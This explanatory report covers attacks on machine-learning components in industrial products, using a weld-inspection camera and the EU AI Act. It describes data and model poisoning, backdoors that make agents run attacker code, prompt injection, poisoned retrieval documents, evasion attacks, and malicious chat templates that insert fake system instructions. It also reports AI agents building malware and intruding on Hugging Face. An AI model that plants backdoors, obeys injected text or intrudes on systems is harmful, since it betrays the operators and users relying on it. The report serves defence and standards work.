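# Securing AI-based products against attacks on their machine-learning components: what European industry must prepare for

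## How an AI component can be attacked, and who has to defend it

Artificial intelligence (AI) security is a branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems built around machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. For instance, a training procedure can use photographs of welds to derive the rules for telling good ones from bad, so nobody writes those rules by hand. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can corrupt the examples, tamper with a model before a company buys it, give the finished model an input crafted to mislead it, or query it repeatedly to extract information its owner wanted to keep private.

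Research on such attacks goes back at least to 2004, when computer scientists showed how to get messages past spam filters that use machine learning. The field is now called adversarial machine learning, and the EU's 2024 AI Act lists five categories of attack that the makers of certain AI systems must guard against. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, most AI in industry is still predictive, meaning that it classifies, scores or measures. Generative models, which produce text or images, are more recent. A camera that inspects welds is a typical predictive product, and it goes through every stage at which an attacker can get in.

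### A weld-inspection camera, from first photograph to update

Audi runs a system of this sort at its plant in Neckarsulm, Germany. Employees used to check the underside of each car body for weld spatter, small metal deposits that can later break a cable. Audi and Siemens then introduced a model that finds the spatter. In January 2026, Audi reported that a robot arm, added in a later upgrade, now grinds the spatter off. A wrong answer from the model therefore misdirects the arm. Audi also plans to move the system onto the cloud platform that about a hundred robots in the same body shop already use to work together. A smaller, hypothetical example is an inspection station that a machine-vision firm sells to a factory. The station photographs every weld, and a model decides which parts pass.

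The model is a large file of numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds in a photograph, compares the model's answer with the one a person has marked as correct, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. After that, the parameters stay fixed. Running the model on a new photograph, which engineers call inference, is arithmetic on pixels and parameters. *Automatic weld seam segmentation for industrial quality control* (Garbin, Venturoso and Todescato, 2026) compared six models that find weld seams on metal parts from a maker of operator cabins. The models ranged from 2.8 million to 69 million parameters.

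For one part of the study, the researchers trained on just 51 laboratory photographs, on which people had outlined every weld by hand. Small collections are common in industry because gathering and labelling images takes time and money. They are also easier to attack, since someone who can add or relabel five pictures controls about a tenth of the set. The researchers then generated altered copies, a standard technique, to reach 510 training images, so one corrupted original would have produced about ten corrupted training images. A dishonest annotator or anyone with write access to the folder could do this kind of damage.

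Fifty-one pictures are few for a model with millions of parameters, so all six models started from parameters that others had trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. How much of such a base model stays unchanged in the product depends on the method. *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet* (2025) describes a weld-defect detector that can start from any of eight networks pre-trained on ImageNet, another public image collection. Its developers can adjust every layer of the network, only the later layers, or only the final one. If they adjust only the final layer, the factory receives all the other layers exactly as the supplier delivered them, including anything hidden in them.

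Some firms buy a trained model instead of training their own. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with a buyer who receives a model from an untrusted third party and must inspect it before use. In this scenario, the attacker controlled the whole training process and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the picture. The model has the same architecture as a clean one and behaves normally on ordinary pictures, so an acceptance test on good and bad welds would not reveal the backdoor.

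Once the station is running, an attacker can also tamper with its inputs by marking the metal, changing the lighting, or altering the image between camera and computer. Anyone who can submit pictures and read the verdicts can use them to learn about the model. Updates reopen the earlier ways in, because the maker collects new photographs from the factory, retrains the model, and sends out a new parameter file. The data sent back to the maker are also a risk. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partners, including Germany's BSI, points out that short-lived process data can persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them.

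### Failure without a bug

In conventional software, a security hole is usually a mistake in the code, such as a missing check that lets an outsider write data where they should not, and a programmer can correct it and ship a patch. A machine-learning model can give a wrong answer without any faulty line of code to correct, because its answers depend on parameters that reflect only the examples in the training set.

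Garbin and colleagues found that weld-inspection models can be fragile even without an attacker. They scored their models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts a seam as found when the predicted and true outlines share at least half of their combined area. Convolutional networks, the most common type in weld inspection, scored up to 0.87 on laboratory photographs. On photographs from the factory floor, which had more reflections and clutter and offered fewer training examples, they scored between 0.22 and 0.48. When the camera moved to about ten centimetres from the weld, a view missing from the training set, the scores of every convolutional network collapsed, while transformers, a newer design, held up far better.

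Some errors are unavoidable. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, note that no machine-learning system reaches 100% in both precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real defects it catches). They add that it is still hard to know when a system will fail.

An attacker searches for those failures on purpose. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, tested seven leading methods for spotting defective products against such a search. An attack program adjusted each image in MVTec AD, a standard set of inspection images, in 1,000 small steps, moving no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. They scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random defective item a higher anomaly score than a random sound one, so guessing yields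 50%. The seven methods scored between 98.0 and 99.9% on clean images, but between 0.0 and 13.7% under attack. These scores are far worse than guessing because the models now usually ranked defective items as more normal than sound ones.

This attacker knew the model completely and edited the digital image directly, which few people around a factory could do. Still, the code contained no error that a patch could correct. The researchers instead trained the model differently. The resulting model scored 71.1% under the same attack, but its score on clean images fell to 88.1%.

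A maker also cannot rely on a mathematical proof that its model is secure. Some cryptographic schemes have such proofs, which hold under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms do not, and that engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. These defences can therefore fail against a new attack.

### Describing the attacker

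No product can withstand every attack, so its maker has to decide which attackers to plan for. The NIST catalogue (AI 100-2 E2025) provides the vocabulary for describing them. It sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment, and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

An attack on integrity makes the model give the answer the attacker wants, so that the station passes a cracked weld, for example. An attack on availability makes the station useless to the people who depend on it, for instance through training data that ruin its overall accuracy or inputs that make each inference slow and use a lot of power. An attack on confidentiality extracts information, such as the model itself or the training photographs, which could show a customer's unreleased part. Vassilev and colleagues call these "privacy" attacks, the usual term in their field, and note that the rest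 of cybersecurity prefers "confidentiality".

For access, the catalogue distinguishes six capabilities:

- With training data control, the attacker inserts or modifies examples.
- Model control means changing the parameters themselves.
- Testing data control means altering what the deployed model sees.
- Source code control extends to the third-party libraries that the training software uses.
- Query access means only that the attacker can submit inputs and read the results, as any customer of a cloud service can.
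- Label limit is really a handicap. It describes an attacker who can add pictures but has no say in their labels.

Attacks require different combinations of access and control. Many attempts to extract information need only query access. A backdoor usually requires control of both training and testing data, because the attacker must first teach the model to respond to a trigger and later present that trigger to the model, for example by placing it in front of a camera.

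Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but engineers test against this case because it is the worst one. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the normal interface. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. For a weld station built on a public base model, a grey-box attacker is the realistic starting assumption, since anyone can download the same base model.

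Keeping a model's internals secret protects it less than one might hope. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques, which don't require knowledge of those internals, typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real model. An attacker who copies a model by querying it gains close to white-box access.

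Engineers can use these terms together to turn a vague worry into a case they can test. For example, a subcontractor wants bad welds to pass, can mark the metal but cannot change the software, and knows which public model the station uses.

### What generative models add

The maker might add an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads the maintenance manuals and explains to workers why the station rejected a part. The older attacks still apply to it. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. They also add a capability called resource control, the ability to alter a document or web page that the model reads while it runs.

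Many of the new attacks work because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text. An attacker can therefore put commands where the system expects data, which is called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues liken the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In the direct form, the user types the commands, while in the indirect form they are in material the assistant reads to answer a question. For example, a supplier's data sheet might contain a line telling the assistant to describe every weld as sound. Prompt injection is more dangerous in agents, which are systems that act on the model's output and feed the results back in, because an injected command can then trigger an action. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

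Generative AI also spreads the work over more organisations. One company typically trains a large foundation model, and others adapt it, host it or build applications on it. A weakness in the foundation model can affect all of those applications.

### The five categories in the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, broadly those in listed sensitive uses or with a safety function in certain regulated products. A station that only sorts parts for quality may fall outside that group, but the article's categories describe its weak points just as well. The European Commission's *Article 15* text calls for technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following.

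| Category | Meaning | At the weld station |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Someone relabels cracked welds as sound before training |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with pre-trained components used in training | The downloaded base model carries a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Marks on the metal make a crack pass |
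| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting training data, parameters or hidden instructions | A competitor rebuilds the model from its verdicts |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model that an attacker can exploit | The model misses welds seen from close up, and someone moves the camera |

The list follows no single principle. Its first three entries name methods of attack, the fourth names a goal, and the fifth names a weakness without defining it. Prompt injection and attacks on availability have no entry of their own, but the paragraph can still cover them, because it opens with a general duty of resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and because "model flaws" can be read broadly. The matching European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists threats to generative models under a separate heading, alongside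 these five.

### Attacks with AI, and attacks on everything around it

People use the phrase "AI and cybersecurity" to mean several things. Bezombes and colleagues distinguish the security of AI itself, the use of AI for defence, and the malicious use of AI. A phishing email written by a language model to trick a factory engineer is a malicious use of AI, whether or not the factory has any models of its own. Marks that fool the factory's weld camera are an attack on AI, even if someone found them by trial and error with a felt pen. An attack can also be both, as in the set-ups Vassilev and colleagues describe, where one language model generates prompts to break a second model's restrictions and a third evaluates the results.

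AI-specific and conventional cybersecurity are harder to separate in practice. Conventional cybersecurity protects the software, hardware and networks around the model, as it would for any digital product. The CEN-CENELEC draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards but states that it still applies. The AI Act's recital on cybersecurity mentions both attacks that use AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, and attacks that exploit the underlying infrastructure.

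A single intrusion can combine conventional and AI-specific attacks. For example, an attacker can steal an administrator's password and then poison the model by swapping the base model used for the next update. Better password protection might have stopped this, but training the model to resist crafted images would not. Such training might stop an attack that uses marks on the metal, where a firewall is no help. A maker needs both kinds of protection because the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and the model is only one component of it, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analysed the original proposal.

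### Who can repair what

The weld station involves at least four parties: the developer of the base model, the maker of the product, the factory that operates it, and whoever holds the data. One company may fill several of these roles. The AI Act calls the product maker the provider and the factory the deployer. The Act's term "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors, but here it means only the factory. CISA and its partners urge plant owners to agree with their suppliers and integrators on who is responsible for what.

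Only the model developer knows what went into the base model, and it is best placed to retrain the model if someone finds a problem. It can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters the contents, so that buyers can check they have the original. This doesn't protect buyers if the original already contained the problem. The developer of a general image model also doesn't know that a buyer will use it to inspect welds.

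Most of the remaining work falls to the product maker, who picks the base model, adapts it, tests the complete station, decides how much detail its answers reveal, and issues updates. But the maker often cannot check how the base model was trained. The inspection method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* works without access to the model's parameters, but it needs the model's raw predictions, a small set of clean pictures, and figures on how often each kind of object appeared in the training data. The maker will often have to get those figures from the same supplier it is trying to check.

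The factory normally cannot change the parameters, but it controls who gets near the parts and the camera, how the station connects to the network, and what happens after a verdict. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems a standing connection into the plant. They also recommend keeping a person in the loop wherever AI would actively control equipment, and having a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual work. The factory has to negotiate other protections before it buys. These include an inventory of the software and models in the product, notice from the vendor of any sign that the AI can act inappropriately, limits on what the vendor does with plant data, and the ability to switch AI features off.

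The data holder, which may be the factory itself or a labelling contractor, can restrict access to the pictures and correct bad labels. But cleaning the data does not repair a model already trained on corrupted pictures, which remains affected until the product maker retrains it, either from scratch or from an earlier saved version.

A repair can therefore require several companies to act in turn. If a backdoor turns up in the base model, the developer has to release a clean version, the maker has to adapt and test it again, and the factory has to keep inspecting welds in the meantime, by hand if necessary. Manual inspection requires people who can still judge a weld by eye. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, and at Neckarsulm the model already does the inspections that employees used to do.

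## Poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained models

Data poisoning and model poisoning, the first two categories in the AI Act's list, corrupt the material a maker uses to build its model. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Spam filters were another early target.

At the weld station, the attacker could be a labelling contractor who marks some cracked welds as sound. The false labels have no effect until the next training run. During that run, most pictures move the parameters toward the correct rule, but the contractor's pictures move them toward accepting cracked welds, and the final parameters reflect both. The station goes into service with the same code as before, and it passes some welds that it should reject.

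### How two pictures can move a boundary

Suppose the station scores each weld from 0 to 10 for how dark and jagged the seam looks, and training only has to find a threshold. The program puts the threshold halfway between the average score of the sound welds and the average score of the cracked ones. The training set has four sound welds, scoring 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four cracked ones, scoring 6, 8, 8 and 10. The averages are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5, and the station classifies all eight welds correctly.

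To make the cracked weld with a score of 6 pass, the attacker only needs to add two pictures of badly cracked welds, each with a score of 10 but labelled "sound". This raises the "sound" average to 4.7 and the threshold to 6.3, so the weld passes. The station still classifies the other seven original welds correctly.

| Poison added, all labelled "sound" | Average of "sound" welds | Average of cracked welds | Threshold |
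|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Two welds scoring 10 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Five welds scoring 6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

Anyone who plots the data will notice a score of 10 among sound welds that score 1 to 3. The attacker could use pictures of milder cracks instead, but would then need five of them to raise the threshold above 6. Real attackers face the same choice between a few conspicuous examples and many inconspicuous ones.

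The search for the best poison has a standard mathematical form. Let D be the clean training data, P the poison and θ the model's parameters. T is the victim's training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training data. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then:

Choose P to minimise A(θ(P)), where θ(P) is the θ that minimises T on D and P together.

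Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation because one minimisation is nested inside the other. In the example, the inner problem is the averaging, and A could be how far the threshold falls below 6. In a real model, the inner problem is a whole training run, so the attacker cannot try many versions of P and has to approximate. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks may require white-box access to the model and its data. An attacker who knows less can work out the poison using a substitute model.

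### From general sabotage to hidden triggers

The crudest poisoning attacks make the whole model worse. Flipping labels at random can do this, but it may require changing a large share of the training set, and the maker will usually notice the drop in accuracy. Poisoning can be harder to spot in plants that use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems. Some of these plants retrain the detector on operating data because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses the real attack.

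Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, such as images of one customer's part, without affecting the rest. In a variant, the attacker targets a whole group of inputs, such as every weld on one grade of steel. The amount of poisoned data needed depends on the size of the group, so a rare grade takes less to attack. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and, for the group variant, cite a proof that there are limits to what any defence can do.

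A backdoor lets the attacker decide later which inputs to affect. In BadNets, the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. Only the patch distinguished these images from correctly labelled ones, so the model learned to base its classification on it. The trained model then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Later attacks used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and natural-looking reflections against image classifiers. A chalk mark might work as a trigger at a weld station.

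All of these attacks are easier if the attacker controls the labels, but some, known as clean-label poisoning, work even when every label is correct. The attacker might supply parts to a factory that photographs the welds and has its own inspectors label them. One technique alters a picture of a sound weld so that the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a particular cracked weld. The inspectors still see a sound weld and label it correctly. When the model learns to pass that picture, it learns to pass the cracked weld as well. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoors, but checking the labels by hand won't reveal them.

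### How much poison an attacker needs

Early research mostly assumed that the poisoned data was already in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an attacker could put it there in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can choose which pictures later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a popular collection of images and captions. Earlier work had found that this share was enough for some attacks.

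Their second method exploited Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit minutes before an article is copied. The snapshot keeps the edit even after moderators undo it. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data. If they did, larger models would be safer, because 0.01% of a huge training set is a lot of text to plant. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received more text. Half of the runs used about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter,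 and the rest, all with the two smallest models, used half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

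Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. When they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. This backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text, but they did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

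Product makers rarely train a language model from scratch. More often, they fine-tune one, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of their own examples. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor meant to make an agent issue hidden calls to its software tools. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 were 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.

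The clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models reacted to at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. An attacker of this kind therefore needs roughly a thousand poisoned examples in a set of at least two thousand. A company that writes and reviews its own examples has a fair chance of noticing that many, but one that buys a large ready-made set may not.

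Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour and also tested whether it survived further training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When an agent met a file path containing a certain company's name, the backdoor made it download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. Success rose from 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

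These figures also show that 250 documents aren't enough for every attack. The number needed evidently depends on what the model has to learn. The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, using the rare string and the largest model, success dropped from 20% to 1.4% of prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values mean little, but the attack clearly became much weaker.

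An outsider also has to get the poison past the filters that developers apply to web data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this would work for comments that an automated program posts under web articles. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which an automated program could do. However, the estimate is based on one public filtering pipeline, and the researchers posted nothing on real websites, some of which might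 have blocked the program.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, their largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank the gap from 19 points to 2.6. Larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor.

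The two teams' results may disagree because they taught their models different things. Graf and colleagues tried to shift a general preference. Most of Hu and colleagues' poisoned data stated a rule linking a trigger to a command, and they suggest that clean training never corrects such a rule because the rule never comes up in it. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters and Graf and colleagues' had 1.3 billion, both far below commercial size. A maker shouldn't count on later training to clean a base model, but the evidence doesn't show that every kind of poison survives it.

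None of these counts applies directly to small image models like those in the weld study, which were trained on 51 photographs. With so few images, a handful of bad labels could matter.

### Tampered models and the files they come in

An outsider who poisons web data has to keep the amount small to avoid notice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious builder who trains a model and gives it away can poison any share of the data, even all of it, while researchers have mostly tested defences at shares of 5% or less. A defence that works at 5% may therefore not work on a model from an unknown source.

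Adapting a pre-trained model may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors designed to survive when a buyer retrains only the last few layers on clean data, which is one of the options for the ship-weld detector described earlier. Other attackers hide the backdoor in the structure of the network, where changing the parameters alone may not remove it. Attackers can also put a backdoor in an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes how a base model behaves. Developers share adapters because they are much smaller than whole models. A backdoored adapter can compromise a clean base model, and checking the base model's hash will not reveal the backdoor.

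Factories that train a model jointly face a related risk. In federated learning, each factory trains on its own pictures and sends only its parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. A compromised factory can send changes that insert a backdoor into the shared model. Servers can discard changes that look unusual, but Vassilev and colleagues report that a determined attacker can shape the changes to avoid detection. Most of these backdoors fade unless the compromised factory keeps taking part regularly.

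A model file can be dangerous even if its parameters are harmless. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can run code as the file loads. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), researchers have identified many malicious repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that use pickle files. Hugging Face scans uploads against lists of allowed and forbidden operations, but such lists are never complete.

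Newer formats can also carry malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them, possibly by fewer people, and all five were still online when Düzgün published.

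Two separate actors had uploaded the models, and both had abused the chat template, a small program in the file that arranges the conversation before the model processes it. When the user entered a certain phrase, one actor's template added a fake system instruction for any agent able to run commands. The other actor had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of the file, where model software does not read it. Days later, this actor changed the templates so that the model would prompt users to run a command that unpacked the program. Safetensors, a rival format, does not allow extra data at the end of a file, but its models also come with chat templates, in a separate file.

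In the same week, the security firm JFrog found a fake language model on Hugging Face whose files stole passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran before any parameters loaded if the user had allowed the repository to run code. An AI agent had built the model and exposed its operator's keys by testing it on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign of real victims.

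Attackers also target the site itself. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system into part of the company's infrastructure. Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. If the intruder had replaced a popular model, however, buyers who trusted the publisher's name would have downloaded the replacement.

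These recent cases are mostly ordinary malware in a new kind of file, whereas Vassilev and colleagues list real cases of poisoned learning. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay corrupted it within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered samples of ransomware to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that ransomware. All three systems kept learning from outsiders' data after release, as a weld station does if its maker retrains it on pictures from the factory. The list contains no backdoor in a downloaded model's parameters, but this is weak evidence of safety because a good backdoor is hard to find.

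### Poisoned documents in a running system

The assistant at the weld station may use retrieval-augmented generation, which draws on stored documents as well as what its model learned in training. When a worker asks why the station rejected a part, the software searches a store of manuals and reports, adds the best-matching passages to the question, and has the model answer from them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that anyone who can put a document into the store can change the answers without altering the training data.

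The planted document must resemble the expected question closely enough for the search to return it, and must lead the model to the wrong answer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), another survey, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. A large document store offers little protection because the model receives only the few passages that match best. The planted document can contain false information, such as a wrong tolerance for a seam, or instructions to the model, in which case the attack is also a prompt injection.

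The AI Act's entry on data poisoning mentions only training data, so this attack fits better under the article's general duty of resilience. It is also easier to undo than the poisoning of training data, because once someone deletes the document, the next answer no longer draws on it. To find that document, the operator needs a record of which passages went into each answer and who added them.

### What the defences catch and what they miss

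The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC treats data poisoning and model poisoning in separate clauses, each with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Prevention starts with provenance records, which show where each example or model came from and who changed it. Makers can use them to choose trusted sources and, after an incident, to find everything that came from a bad one. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers of language models treat user comments separately from the rest of a web page, and flag pages where anyone can post without logging in. But a good record of origin, such as the labelling contractor's pictures would have, does not show that the content is sound.

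Cryptographic hashes stop the expired-domain attack if the maintainer publishes one for every picture, and six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted such checks. But harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also make the check fail, so users lose good data. For Wikipedia snapshots, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits.

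Checking the hash of a GGUF file from Hugging Face would have revealed a rewritten chat template, but not malware already in the original upload. A company can reduce the risk further by loading models only in formats that cannot run code, refusing to run code from the repository, and opening new files first on an isolated machine. These measures do not protect against a backdoor in the model's parameters.

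Data filters look for the poison itself. Some remove examples that lie far from the others, which would catch the two welds scoring 10 in the worked example, though it might miss the five scoring 6. An older method leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy, but a backdoor hardly affects accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues report that filters work better when the poison is a fairly large part of the data, and that two well-known filters failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. Poisoned text is even harder to filter. Much of Hu and colleagues' poison read like normal technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and this kind worked better than imitation conversations, which a filter could have spotted more easily.

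A maker can also limit the damage during training, for example by splitting the data into separate groups, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. Suppose 17 models vote 12 to 5 to reject a weld. Each added picture goes into one group and can change at most one vote, so an attacker would need at least four pictures to reverse the decision. Few defences offer such a mathematical guarantee. But if the maker has only 51 photographs, each model would be trained on three, and accuracy would be poor.

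If the poison gets through training, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Even a tester who knew the trigger would have seen little at first, because the backdoor became strong only after clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. A product maker that tests a base model only at delivery can therefore miss a backdoor that its own training later brings out, so poisoning tests are also needed after each training stage.

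Backdoor scanners examine the finished model. One type searches for a small pattern that changes the model's classification of almost any picture, since a clean model should have no such pattern. It is generally designed for triggers that look the same every time, so it can miss triggers that move or change with the picture. Another type trains a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, which requires training thousands of example models.

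More fundamentally, Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor can look just like something the model learned from untampered data. For example, if one careful supplier stamps its parts, a model may learn from such data that the stamp means a sound weld. A scanner can't tell this from a planted trigger unless it assumes something about the attack. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that defences during and after training rely on white-box access. A maker that rents a model over the internet has to leave these defences to the model's supplier.

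After poison is found, the most reliable repair is to retrain the model from a clean starting point. The maker must have kept an earlier version, the training data and the relevant dates, and must know when the poison arrived. Poison forensics can help by tracing a wrong output back to the training examples that caused it. Training the affected model further on clean data is cheaper but unreliable, because Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived it well. If the poison is in a purchased base model and its developer releases no clean version, the maker may have to switch to another model.

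Since no check guarantees a clean model, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what the model does. An agent with a backdoor still has to issue the harmful command, and the software around it can block that command or ask a person to approve it, whatever the trigger was. A weld station only passes or rejects parts, so the factory would have to check those decisions, for example by cutting open a random sample of the parts that passed. That would probably expose a shifted threshold before long, but it could easily miss a backdoor that an attacker triggers with a chalk mark twice a year.

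## Inputs crafted to make a model err

An attacker who cannot reach the training data or the base model can still alter an input so that the deployed model gives a wrong output. This is called an evasion attack. At the weld station, the input is a photograph, and the attacker might want a cracked weld to pass inspection.

Let f(x) be the model's answer for an input x. The attacker looks for a change d, no larger than some limit e, for which f(x + d) differs from f(x). The altered input x + d is called an adversarial example. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign in front of a car, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

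Researchers measure the size of d in several ways. Most often they cap the change to each value separately, as in the PatchGuard tests. They may instead cap the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the number of changed pixels, which suits stickers better. The cap is a rough way to ensure that a person would still see a cracked weld. Attackers face other limits outside images. Someone disguising malware, for instance, can only make changes that leave the program working.

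### How small changes add up

The simplest model to attack is a linear one, which multiplies each feature of the input (here, each pixel value) by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the station rejects a weld when the score is above 0. Changing feature i by dᵢ changes the score by wᵢdᵢ. If no change may exceed e, the attacker can take at most e|wᵢ| off the score through that feature, by lowering it if its weight is positive and raising it if its weight is negative. Doing this to every feature lowers the score by:

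e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a model has 1,000 features, each with an absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 10. An attacker who changes each feature by e can therefore lower the score by 10e. If a cracked weld has a score of 2, any change above 0.2 per feature can turn the rejection into a pass.

Each of these changes moves the score by only about 0.002, but all in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06. A model can therefore work well despite a dusty lens and still fail against an attacker. More features make the attack easier. With 10,000 features of the same weight and the same score of 2, changes just above 0.02 would be enough.

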